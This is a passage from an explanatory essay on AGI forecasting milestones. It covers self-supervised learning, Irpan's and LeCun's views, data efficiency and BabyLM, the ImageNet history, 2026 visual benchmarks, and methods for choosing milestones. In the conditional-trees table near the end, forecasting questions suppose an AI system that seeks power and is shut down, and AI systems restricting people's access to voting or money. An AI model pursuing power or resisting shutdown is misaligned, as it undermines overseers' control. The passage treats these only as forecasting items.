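The third step needs both halves. If training only rewarded similarity, the network could get a perfect score by producing the same vector for every picture, a failure called collapse. The loss for one copy prevents this:

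L = −log₂ [exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ)]

The similarity to the matching copy is s₊, and the sum runs over that copy and all the non-matching pictures. The constant τ controls how much differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.5, the similarity to the matching copy is 0.9, and the similarity to each of two non-matching pictures is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.49 bits. If the network collapses, all three similarities are 1, the fraction is one third, and the loss rises to 1.58 bits.

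Contrastive learning needs no labels, but it still relies on some human judgement because people choose how to alter the pictures. Cropping and resizing train the network to disregard an object's position and size. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that this helps the network recognise a cat but makes it worse at locating it. He called such alterations a temporary necessary evil. He also disliked the need for non-matching pictures, because two images can differ in so many ways that the network may need a huge number of them. He preferred newer methods that prevent collapse without them.

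Masked learning is closer to what language models do. A program hides parts of an image, and the network is trained to reconstruct them from the rest. The loss is usually the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. LeCun said that no method of this kind had worked well for images until very recently, when a group at Meta succeeded.

Training a network to minimise squared error works badly when several outcomes are plausible. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If the network guesses black, it is wrong by 1 half the time, so its expected squared error is 0.5. If it guesses mid-grey, it is always wrong by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. The network therefore learns to predict grey, which is never the right answer. The visible parts of a single photograph usually rule out most of the alternatives, but those of a film often leave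 several plausible.

### Irpan's three forecasts

Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who worked on robots, thought the need for labels would hold AI back. When he entered the field around 2015, most progress came from larger models and larger labelled datasets. He reasoned that producing ten times as many labels takes ten times as many people, while building a model ten times bigger does not.

Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, compared two studies of how AI improves with scale to estimate how much more data a bigger model would need. The image recognition figures in the first study implied that a model ten times larger needed 10^(1/0.573), or about 56 times as much data. The second study, of language models on a fixed computing budget, implied only 10^0.74, or about 5.5 times as much. Irpan rounded this down to 4, which he still considered a lot of extra labelling.

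But by 2020 the labels were starting to look unnecessary. SimCLR and two related methods had impressed Irpan. GPT-3 had learned from web text without a person checking every sentence, and it could do a surprisingly wide range of tasks. Irpan moved his forecasts for AGI, which he defined as a system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work.

| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
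|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | not given | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | not given | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |

It is hard to say how much of the 2020 change was due to unsupervised learning. Irpan also thought he had underestimated how much researchers' tools would improve. He now attributed 65% of progress, up from 50%, to computing power, which grows faster than the supply of researchers' ideas. He had also decided his first forecast was too confident. A less confident forecaster spreads the same probability over more years, so the 10% date would probably have come forward even without good news about AI.

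The median is therefore a better guide, and it moved by only five years. Unsupervised learning can hardly account for all of that change, although slow progress on transferring skills between tasks pushed the median in the opposite direction. Irpan admitted that he chose the exact years by gut feeling.

He kept the change small partly because he doubted that unsupervised learning would work as well beyond language. By 2015 it had produced useful representations of words but "nothing great for images". Perhaps language was unusually easy to learn from because it is made of parts that people combine in regular ways. If so, GPT-3's success would be weak evidence that unsupervised learning works on other kinds of data.

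By 2024 some of that doubt had gone. Irpan noted that AI systems could now handle images and sound, and he thought video generators were "uncanny" but making good progress. Yet he said that advances in unsupervised learning no longer affected his timeline, because he attributed them to more computing power. He had already taken the basic method into account in 2020.

He changed his forecast in 2024 because of the general success of making models bigger. He thought AGI could come fairly soon if that success continued but would take a long time if it stopped, so he made his 10% date seven years earlier and left his median unchanged.

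Training still required some labels. In 2020 Irpan had guessed that it would be very difficult to give a next-word predictor anything like an intention. But further training on examples of instructions and good responses made a model follow instructions well enough to be useful. People wrote many of those examples and also rated the model's answers. This took far fewer labels than Irpan had feared, because the model had already learned most of what it needed from raw text. He thought LeCun's cake analogy had come "slightly true".

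Reinforcement learning has become much more important since then. From late 2024, AI companies improved their models' reasoning by rewarding correct answers to mathematical and programming problems. A computer can check many of these answers, so the earlier need for labels has not returned. Companies apply this training to models that have already learned from huge amounts of text, which is how Irpan expected people to use reinforcement learning in the long run.

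By 2024, he was more worried about data. Once models no longer needed scarce labels, companies had trained them on most of the public internet. Each further improvement needed much more data than the last, so text could run short within four years of the end of the label shortage. He expected models to start generating much of their own training data, but he was unsure how soon.

### LeCun's table

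LeCun accepted that self-supervised learning had been extremely successful on text, but he did not think text was enough for human-level intelligence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example that if he pushes a table with an object on it, people find it obvious that the object will move too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so a model that learned only from text would never know it, even if it was as powerful as a "GPT 5000".

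GPT-4 came out the following year. It correctly answered that the object would normally move with the table, and it could explain the role of friction.

LeCun was therefore wrong about this example, perhaps because text does contain the information. Textbooks discuss friction, and novels describe people who bump into tables and spill the drinks. A model may also be able to combine facts that no single text puts together. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. However, GPT-4 is an imperfect test of a claim about text alone, because OpenAI also trained it to accept images.

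The question is less useful for testing newer models, since the example became famous and the answer may be in their training data. One correct answer about a table also doesn't show that a model could predict what will happen in an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun's more general claim was that text contains only a tiny part of what we know about the physical world, and GPT-4's answer does not refute that. But the answer makes it harder to say in advance which parts are missing. Forecasters with long timelines who were confident that language models could not learn such facts from text had good reason to shorten their timelines in 2023.

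### Learning from video

LeCun's favourite source of common sense was video, which shows that objects on a table move when the table does. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that YouTube probably contained enough raw data for a machine to learn what a cat knows about the world. But he said no one had really succeeded in training a system to represent the visual world just by watching video.

The main obstacle is uncertainty. A language model can give a separate probability to each of the 100,000 or so words in its vocabulary, but a video model can't do this for every possible next frame, because even a frame of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A system can predict a single frame, but if it minimises squared error it will average all the plausible futures, just as the network in the earlier example produced grey.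 If a ball might roll left or right, the predicted frame shows a faint smear on both sides. By 2017 LeCun's group had made its predictions sharper by training a second network to tell real frames from predicted ones, but LeCun said they were far from a complete solution.

He came to prefer a method that predicts vectors instead of pixels. One network turns the first part of a clip into a vector, another does the same for the next part, and training makes the second vector predictable from the first. The system can then ignore details such as the movement of every leaf. As with photographs, it needs some protection against collapse, because a vector that is the same for every clip is very easy to predict.

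Meta tested this idea on a large scale in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop. The model learned from more than a million hours of unlabeled internet video. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms and their movements. It could then plan how to pick up and place objects with real robot arms in laboratories that had not appeared in its training data. This is direct evidence that a system can learn something useful about the physical world by watching it, though picking up and moving an object is much simpler than what a cat can do.

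Video generators have made more visible progress. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, produces a scene that a user can move around in, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. It must have learned a lot about how scenes change as the viewer moves. But a scene can look right and still have the wrong physics. Systems that respond to written prompts also usually learn from video with captions, so they aren't a pure test of learning without human descriptions.

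Some sceptics still consider learning from video an unsolved problem that researchers must solve before AGI. In 2025 they argued that words are natural units with meanings, whereas a single pixel means nothing. To predict what a car will do at a red light, a system needs to know that cars stay on the road and that red means stop. It therefore seems to need the concepts it is supposed to learn from the video.

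The same argument would have applied to text, though. To predict the total on a bill, a model must understand something about the bill, and language models learned to do that gradually by predicting easier things first. The point about pixels is stronger, but methods like V-JEPA 2's were designed to avoid that problem. The sceptics are right that video has had no success comparable to GPT-3's, in which one simple objective produced a wide range of abilities, but there has been some progress.

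AGI may not require learning from video if it covers only non-physical work, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. LeCun would probably disagree, because he thinks even abstract reasoning depends on a model of the physical world.

### How much data a child needs

Even with text, machines need more data to learn than people do. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on the website of Wellesley College's computer science department, calculates that a child hears at most 105 million words by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. It estimates that the real figure is 10 to 100 times smaller. Meta's Llama 3.1 models learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times the upper limit for a child.

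One explanation is that evolution has already done much of the learning. The essay replies that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes of information, which has to describe the whole body, while even the smallest Llama 3.1 model needs about 12 gigabytes of memory. Genes also can't contain the vocabulary of any particular language. This is a good argument against the idea that babies inherit something like a trained language model. But they could still inherit a method of learning that works much better than the ones we use to train AI, and the essay accepts that they probably do.

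Word counts also leave out most of what a child learns from. She sees the dog while her father says "dog", and she can pull its tail. LeCun estimates that her eyes provide far more information than her ears. She may need so few words because she has already learned about the world in other ways. If so, AI's slow progress in learning from video would help explain why language models need so much text.

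The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from roughly the number of words a child encounters. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), it aims to find more efficient training methods and to make models more useful for studying how people learn. Competitors may use up to 100 million words in the main "Strict" track and up to 10 million in "Strict-Small".

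The 100-million-word cap is close to the essay's upper limit for a four-year-old, but the conditions are quite unlike childhood. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules do not limit computing power and allow ten passes through the data. A model in the Strict track can therefore read a billion words in total. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first year's datasets was the kind of language a child might plausibly encounter. The rest included high-quality writing such as Wikipedia.

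The 2025 competition had separate rankings for standard language tasks and for how closely a model resembled people. The Strict-Small winner on the language tasks was a masked model, which learned by predicting hidden words. Its designers changed which words were hidden during training so that it learned more from the same text. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which should show whether such methods work only in English.

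Much of the scoring concerns grammar. In one standard test, BLiMP, the model is given two nearly identical sentences and should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. A good score after training on 10 million words is evidence that a learner can pick up a lot of grammar from a realistic amount of language, without being born knowing it. The score is much weaker evidence about common sense. The competition also tests world knowledge and the ability to keep track of objects in a story, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats those results as supplementary because they appear noisier.

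Other researchers have used what a child sees as well as hears. In 2024 a group at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a head-mounted camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network had no built-in knowledge of language, but it learned to match many everyday words to pictures of the right objects, including some that looked different from the ones in the video. A two-year-old can do much more with the word "ball" than match it to a picture of a ball.

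*AI Learning Efficiency* concludes, based on its own view of intelligence, that a system that learns so inefficiently should not count as generally intelligent. If AGI instead means matching people at nearly all valuable work, the amount of data a system needs matters only if it stops the system from doing that work. A company can afford to train a model on a million times as much text as a person reads if millions of customers then use it.

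Needing a lot of data is a harder problem to avoid when the data does not exist. A scientist with a new instrument, or a manager in her first week at an unusual company, has to learn from a few examples that no earlier text describes. Large language models can do some of this. Since GPT-3, they have been able to learn a simple task from a few examples in a prompt, much as LeCun's self-supervised systems were meant to need only a few labelled pictures of an elephant once they had learned to see. A forecaster who is worried about data efficiency should therefore pay more attention to how many examples a trained model needs for a really new job, and whether it can keep what it learns (the problem of continual learning), than to the size of its original training set.

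## What happened to the milestone of perceiving images?

Machines learned to recognise objects from labelled photographs years before they learned to write from raw text. Before machines could recognise objects, many researchers considered sight a deeper test than chess or algebra, because people see without effort but nobody could write down the rules they follow. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers recording the red, green and blue light at each point. If a dog turns its head or walks into the shade, most of the numbers change, and a photograph of a chihuahua has quite different numbers from one of a German shepherd.

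Early researchers expected quick progress. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT proposed that about ten students work on vision over a single summer. His plan included many tasks that vision researchers were still working on half a century later.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the wider pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but hard or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that our ancestors evolved good eyesight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, but we have reasoned abstractly for only a short time, so reasoning feels hard to us even though it may need much less computation. By this argument, a computer beating the world chess champion in 1997 was little reason to shorten an AGI timeline, and computers that could see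 would have been a much better one.

### How ImageNet turned sight into a score

In 2009 a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li introduced ImageNet, a collection that grew to over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories. Online workers labelled the photographs by hand. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly competition using 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million photographs. Every team trained its program on the same photographs, and the organisers scored all the programs on the same hidden set.

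The main score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the program's five guesses. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, cut this to 16.4%, while the runner-up had an error of about 26%.

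AlexNet was a convolutional network, in which the first layer slides small filters across the photograph. Each filter responds to a simple pattern, such as an edge between a dark and a light area. Later layers combine these responses into more complex features, and the last layer gives each category a score. The filters come from training, which adjusts them to bring the network's answers closer to the human labels. Researchers knew how to build such networks in the 1980s, but as LeCun recalls in *Helping robots see the big picture*, they had neither the computers nor the data to train them well.

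The error kept falling, to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the competition. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015), by a Microsoft group, reported an error of 4.94% against a human error of 5.1%, and claimed this was the first published win over people. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, another Microsoft network. ResNet was the first competition winner to beat the human figure, but the February paper came months earlier.

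### What the human figure measured

The 5.1% came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who labelled 1,500 of the test photographs for *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). He had practised on other ImageNet pictures, and his screen showed 13 example photographs for each category. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, had already beaten a second person that year, with an error of 5.8% on pictures where the person's error was about 12.0%.

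The organisers also estimated the error rate of an "optimistic" human, who mislabels a photograph only when both people did. On the 204 photographs that both people labelled, it was 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9%. Karpathy later wrote, in a March 2015 post excerpted on Hatena Bookmark, that human accuracy lies on a trade-off curve, where more effort leads to fewer mistakes.

Microsoft's system also beat the human score by only 0.16 percentage points, or two or three photographs in 1,500. With a sample of that size, chance alone could easily move the human score by half a point.

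More importantly, many of the human mistakes had little to do with eyesight. The two main causes were failing to make fine distinctions and not knowing that a category existed. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, and someone who can't tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier can still see the dog. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

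The labels were unreliable too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the competition's validation photographs, a separate set that researchers use to compare programs, and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs should have had more than one label. A network could still get a very low top-5 error, because its five guesses might include both the right label and the official one. It could also learn the labellers' habits. When Volkov and colleagues corrected the labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for networks trained on ImageNet's own labels and by 5–6% for more general models.

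The networks also relied heavily on background and texture. One of them mistook a sofa with a leopard-print cover for a jaguar. *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (Lexica, 2018), a MetaFilter post, summarises experiments by Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of neural networks. The networks labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and goats in trees as birds. The two-year-old Brooks had in mind would not make these mistakes.

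### Karpathy's photograph

Karpathy had already explained why naming objects was not enough. In October 2012, the month AlexNet's victory became public, Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, discussed a photograph of Barack Obama playing a joke on a colleague who was weighing himself. He tried to list what a computer would need to know to understand it:

- The room has three mirrors, so some of the people are reflections.
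- One of the men is Obama, although his face covers only a few pixels.
- Another man is standing on a scale. The scale is a few white pixels on a pale background, and his posture is the better clue.
- Obama has one foot on the scale, which is a fact about the room in three dimensions.
- Scales measure force, so this one will show too high a weight.
- The man can't see Obama's foot and probably can't feel it.
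- People are sensitive about their weight, so in a few seconds he will be confused.
- The people behind him can see this coming and find it funny.
- It is funnier because nobody expects a president to do it.

Even people get some of this wrong. Karpathy thought the men were in a hallway, but *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) places them in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas.

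Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with this task. He doubted that more data and a few better training tricks would be enough, partly because he couldn't see where a computer would get data about how scales work. He suspected a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

Researchers then made progress on separate parts of the list with two kinds of program, neither of which could have explained the joke. FastML's *what you wanted to know about ai* reports that several laboratories published programs that captioned photographs around the end of 2014, and that Karpathy released the code for one of them. Communications of the ACM describes a Facebook program that used clues such as posture to recognise people whose faces were hidden. Given one picture of a person, it found the same person in other photographs 83% of the time.

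In March 2023 Karpathy, who had just returned to OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the company's new GPT-4 had solved his picture. But he worried that his original post about it, or something based on that post, was in the training data. The post lists nearly everything a good answer should contain, so the photograph has the same weakness as LeCun's question about the table.

New photographs are a better test. People now give chatbots their own pictures every day and usually get sensible explanations. GPT-4 and its successors learned about scales and embarrassment mostly from text, without the body that Karpathy thought they might need.

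They can still fail at individual items on his list. He expected a computer to work out what the man on the scale could see. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture of a little fox that faces the viewer but is looking to the left. Four leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had three attempts each and answered every time that the fox was looking at the viewer. In another picture, a jagged speech bubble contains the nonsense word "cirto", which the same models all read as "grito", Spanish for "shout".

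In both mistakes, the model seems to have described what such a picture usually contains rather than what this one showed. Relying on what is usual helps with Karpathy's photograph, where a man's posture makes a scale under his feet likely, but it leads to errors when a picture contains something unusual, as jokes often require.

### Tests that people find easy

Since 2024, researchers have written many visual tests that need almost no knowledge. BlindTest, one of the earliest, consists of questions about simple shapes, such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. Four leading models of 2024 averaged under 60% on these questions, which a sighted person should never miss.

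*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with children. Its 388 questions draw on textbooks for under-12s and standard tests of visual development, and include following a line through a tangle and counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% overall and 20.5% on counting blocks.

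Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 answered a short, 20-question version of the test in one school lesson. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is a very rough estimate because there were so few questions and all the children came from one school population.

Perhaps the models could see the answers but not put them into words. People often solve a maze by drawing on it, so Chen and colleagues also asked image generators to draw their solutions. The best one got 18.3% right on a selection of the questions, and none solved any of the mazes.

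People keep looking back at a picture as they reason about it. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) suspected that models instead take it in once and then reason from something like a description. To test this, they wrote programs that draw shapes too irregular to describe in a sentence, and used an image generator to turn the drawings into realistic scenes. A tangle of loops, for example, became ropes on driftwood. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions, taking about half a minute on each. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

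Longer reasoning hardly helped. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum multiplied the cost by almost 100 but raised its score by only about eight percentage points. When the models had to follow a path and list what it passed, most had made an error after one or two steps. Allowing them to write image-processing programs helped much more. Claude Fable 5 then scored 50.6%, taking about 14 minutes per question, but it often failed to detect errors in a program's output. In one maze, the program classified a shadowed hedge as a path and the model accepted the result.

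| Test (2026) | Questions | People | Best model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, January | 388 | 94.1% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 49.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| ActiveVision, July | 85 | 96.1% | GPT-5.5, 10.6%; Claude Fable 5 with code, 50.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| HumanSightBench, November | 2,876 | Three annotators had to agree on every answer | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% in three attempts | Su and colleagues |

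HumanSightBench is the only one of the three that includes GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved 84% of the questions about tracing lines but only 27.5% of those about counting. When asked how many rings in a picture were the same colour as a marked one, it answered 56, 78 and 121 in three attempts, while the correct number was 106. The percentages are generous, because a question counts as solved if any of the three attempts is right.

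The scores can also understate how well models perceive images, because Su and colleagues kept only questions that people could answer and then removed those that were too easy for the models. Suppose a model can answer 980 out of 1,000 simple questions about pictures. If the researchers remove 940 that every model gets right, the model answers 40 of the remaining 60, and its score drops from 98% to 67%. Astra's 65.6% therefore doesn't mean that it misunderstands a third of what people show it.

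The screening also makes progress harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 37.2%, so Astra looks like a huge improvement. Some of that gap may come from the screening, if the researchers chose questions that models of Sol's generation had failed. But on the line-tracing questions, the score rose from 28% for Sol to 84% for Astra, and selection is unlikely to explain all of that rise. Because of this improvement, the BabyVision scores from January are probably out of date.

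### Watching a film

Davis's film test is much harder than explaining a photograph, because the program has to connect events that may be an hour apart. Models usually receive video as a series of still frames. At one frame per second, a two-hour film is 7,200 frames, and if each takes 250 tokens, the film comes to 1.8 million tokens. *Kimi K3*, which describes a leading open model, gives the model's limit as about 1.05 million tokens. A model with that limit has to skip frames or store them in less detail, and it may miss a half-second glance between two characters.

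Models have improved quickly on long video, although the clearest comparison with humans dates from 2024. HourVideo asks multiple-choice questions about recordings of 20 minutes to two hours from head-mounted cameras. Human experts scored 85.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. On Video-MME, which uses online videos of up to an hour, Google reported 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, up from about 75% for the best model a year earlier.

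Neither test is quite what Davis described, because multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones and most of the videos have no plot. If the film is famous, a model may have been trained on a summary and dozens of reviews. Subtitles also reveal much of the story to a model that can't follow the pictures. A convincing test would use a film that nobody has written about yet, with questions about things the characters do but never mention. Marcus said in September 2026 that no AI had passed his version, which is a reason to doubt that the film test has been passed, but he had not published a trial of the newest models.

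### How far each result should have moved a timeline

Recognising objects is the part of the milestone that machines reached first, and the 2012 result was better evidence about AGI than the win over people in 2015. AlexNet showed that a general method of learning, with enough data and computing power, could do what decades of hand-written rules had not. LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition* compares living through these years to watching the discovery of the atom. A forecaster who had expected inventing machine vision to take decades should have cut much of that time from her timeline. By 2015, the trend was so plain that passing the human error rate of 5.1% was little surprise. After Microsoft's February paper, one online commenter extrapolated the trend to an error of about 3% by the end of the year, and ResNet reached 3.57%.

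Better vision was also a tool for other research. Irpan recalls that in 2015, features learned from ImageNet were the closest thing the field had to general behaviour, because researchers could reuse them for other tasks. Many of the promising results in robotics came from better vision. Irpan took a few years off his forecast to account for better tools of all kinds, which seems about right for vision, given how far robot hands still lag behind.

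In about 2023, AI systems also became able to explain an ordinary photograph. Anyone who had agreed with Karpathy that this might take a body and years of experience had reason to shorten their timeline by many years. Forecasters who had already done so because of GPT-3 should have shortened theirs less, since the same kind of training on text supplied most of the knowledge GPT-4 needed to explain the joke.

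AI models still can't examine images carefully, and this matters even for AGI that does no physical work. Zhang and colleagues note that radiologists have to search a whole X-ray, and that in about 30% of the cases where they miss a lung nodule, they never looked directly at it. A model that loses count of rings would be a poor replacement for a radiologist. A forecaster should allow some time for this obstacle, but the improvement in line tracing within 2026 is a strong argument against allowing decades.

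Moravec's paradox has held up only in part. Contrary to what it suggests, computers could name the objects in a photograph years before they could write a decent essay. Yet in 2026 a model that can prove new theorems may still fail at a visual puzzle for six-year-olds. Forecasters who use the paradox to argue for long timelines now need to specify which visual abilities they mean.

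## How do researchers choose milestones systematically?

Davis, Etzioni and LeCun mostly chose milestones from problems they knew well. Other researchers have tried to replace personal choice with procedures. They have mapped which advances depend on others, measured how much each possible event would change a forecast, collected tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, and borrowed psychologists' lists of human abilities.

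### Mapping which advances depend on others

Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge took up Etzioni's idea of canaries and gave it a more exact meaning. For Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, a canary is a milestone that many other milestones depend on. They proposed finding canaries in three steps:

1. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, such as human-level AI.
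2. A group of experts draws a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely.
3. The group picks out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks the only route to something important.

They thought interviewers shouldn't ask machine-learning researchers for the milestones directly, because nobody is trained to know the route to human-level AI. But these researchers know where their own methods fail, and psychologists know which human abilities machines lack. Interviewers can ask both groups about these limitations and turn each one into a milestone.

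*Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper by Cremer and Whittlestone, tested a method for choosing milestones using interviews with 25 experts. Fourteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others came from psychology, animal cognition, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The milestones were for high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as an average adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. The experts' answers to questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do produced 34 milestones. These ranged from grammar and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when out of sight) to common sense and conscious perception.

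One part of the graph concerned flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that the system can later retrieve and revise. Cremer and Whittlestone drew arrows from it to five other milestones:

- reinterpreting old data in the light of new information;
- continual learning;
- learning from a changing stream of data;
- acting in environments where the reward comes long after the action;
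- reasoning by analogy.

The 2020 paper proposed two canaries, flexible memory and symbol-like representations. The second is the ability to break what a system perceives into separate abstract parts and attach symbols to them. Cremer and Whittlestone thought grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory depended on this ability. The 2021 paper added a third canary, the use of concepts not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

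In the trial, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph by themselves, without the group, and called it far from definitive. The same 25 interviews led to two canaries in one paper and three in the next, so the result depends heavily on who draws the arrows and when. It also depends on how finely the experts divide up the milestones. For example, continual learning and learning from a changing stream of data are nearly the same thing, and merging them would leave flexible memory with one fewer arrow. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own terms and accepted that several milestones might describe the same problem.

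Progress since then has not clearly confirmed the graph. Language models now write grammatical English and prove theorems, which were supposed to depend on symbol-like representations. Perhaps networks developed such representations while learning to predict text, or perhaps grammar and mathematics never needed them. Researchers would have to look inside the networks to find out, so AI could reach a canary milestone of this kind without anyone noticing. Flexible memory seems a better canary because people can test from the outside whether a system remembers what it learned last week.

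The graph also has no dates. An arrow means that one advance helps another, but the second might follow in a year or in 20. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested adding timescales in future work. Without them, a forecaster who sees AI reach a canary milestone knows which research to watch next, but not how many years to take off her timeline.

### Asking what would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel described earlier, starts with what forecasters believe rather than with the technology. It asks them for the probability of some final outcome, and then how that probability would change if various earlier events happened. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each fork is an event that may or may not happen and each branch ends in a revised probability.

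McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested the method on a different outcome from AGI, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They counted any fall in the population below 5,000 people as extinction. The procedure would be the same for an AGI date:

1. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts and 3 superforecasters gave their probability of extinction. They then proposed earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot.
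2. The researchers turned these proposals into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether an event has happened.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose a much smaller set.
4. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts, who were much more worried about AI, answered between three and six questions each.

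To compare the questions, the researchers calculated each one's value of information (VOI), which is how much uncertainty about the final outcome a forecaster expects the answer to remove. For an outcome with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. If U is the final outcome and c is the earlier event, the value of information is:

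VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U | c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U | not c))]

People who are nearly certain have little uncertainty to remove, so McCaslin and colleagues divided the VOI by H(P(U)). This gives the VOI as a percentage of its maximum, with 100% for a question that would settle the matter completely.

The forecaster from the Bayes' rule example gave early AGI a 30% chance, and thought there was a 45% chance that some system would reach her milestone in time. Success would raise her probability of early AGI to 53%, and failure would lower it to 11%. Her uncertainty is 0.88 bits now, and would be 1.00 bits after success and 0.50 bits after failure. Her expected uncertainty is therefore 0.45 × 1.00 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.72 bits, so the VOI is 0.16 bits, or 18% of the maximum. Success would leave her less certain than she is now, because 53% is close to even odds. The milestone is informative on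 average because failure would make her fairly confident that AGI is not coming early. For the milestone that she expected to be reached whether AGI was early or late, the VOI is only about 0.4% of the maximum.

McCaslin and colleagues also defined the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer to a question should narrow the disagreement between two forecasters. It is negative if they expect the answer to widen their disagreement. The commenter was asking Kokotajlo and Lifland for a milestone with a high value of discrimination.

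The table gives the average percentage of the maximum for some of the questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money, the internet, or some housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
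| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high but safety gets too little political attention and looks very difficult | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
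| By 2030, AI passes a Turing test that is the subject of a well-known bet | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| By 2040, AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions on forecasting websites.

The last two rows are the kind of milestones people name for AGI, but they were of almost no use to the superforecasters. On average, the superforecasters thought human-level AI by 2040 was about as likely as not, but its arrival would hardly have changed their estimate of extinction risk. It would matter a great deal to a forecast of when AGI will arrive, so researchers who want milestones for AGI timelines can't simply borrow the best questions from this study.

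The rankings are also fragile. One superforecaster thought there was only a 0.5% chance of AI systems keeping many people from voting or using their money by 2030, but that if it happened, their estimate of the probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. This answer alone scored 25% of the maximum, and the other seven answers must have averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between the superforecasters' average scores for different questions were statistically significant. Two of the superforecasters also roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction between July 2023 and the spring of 2024.

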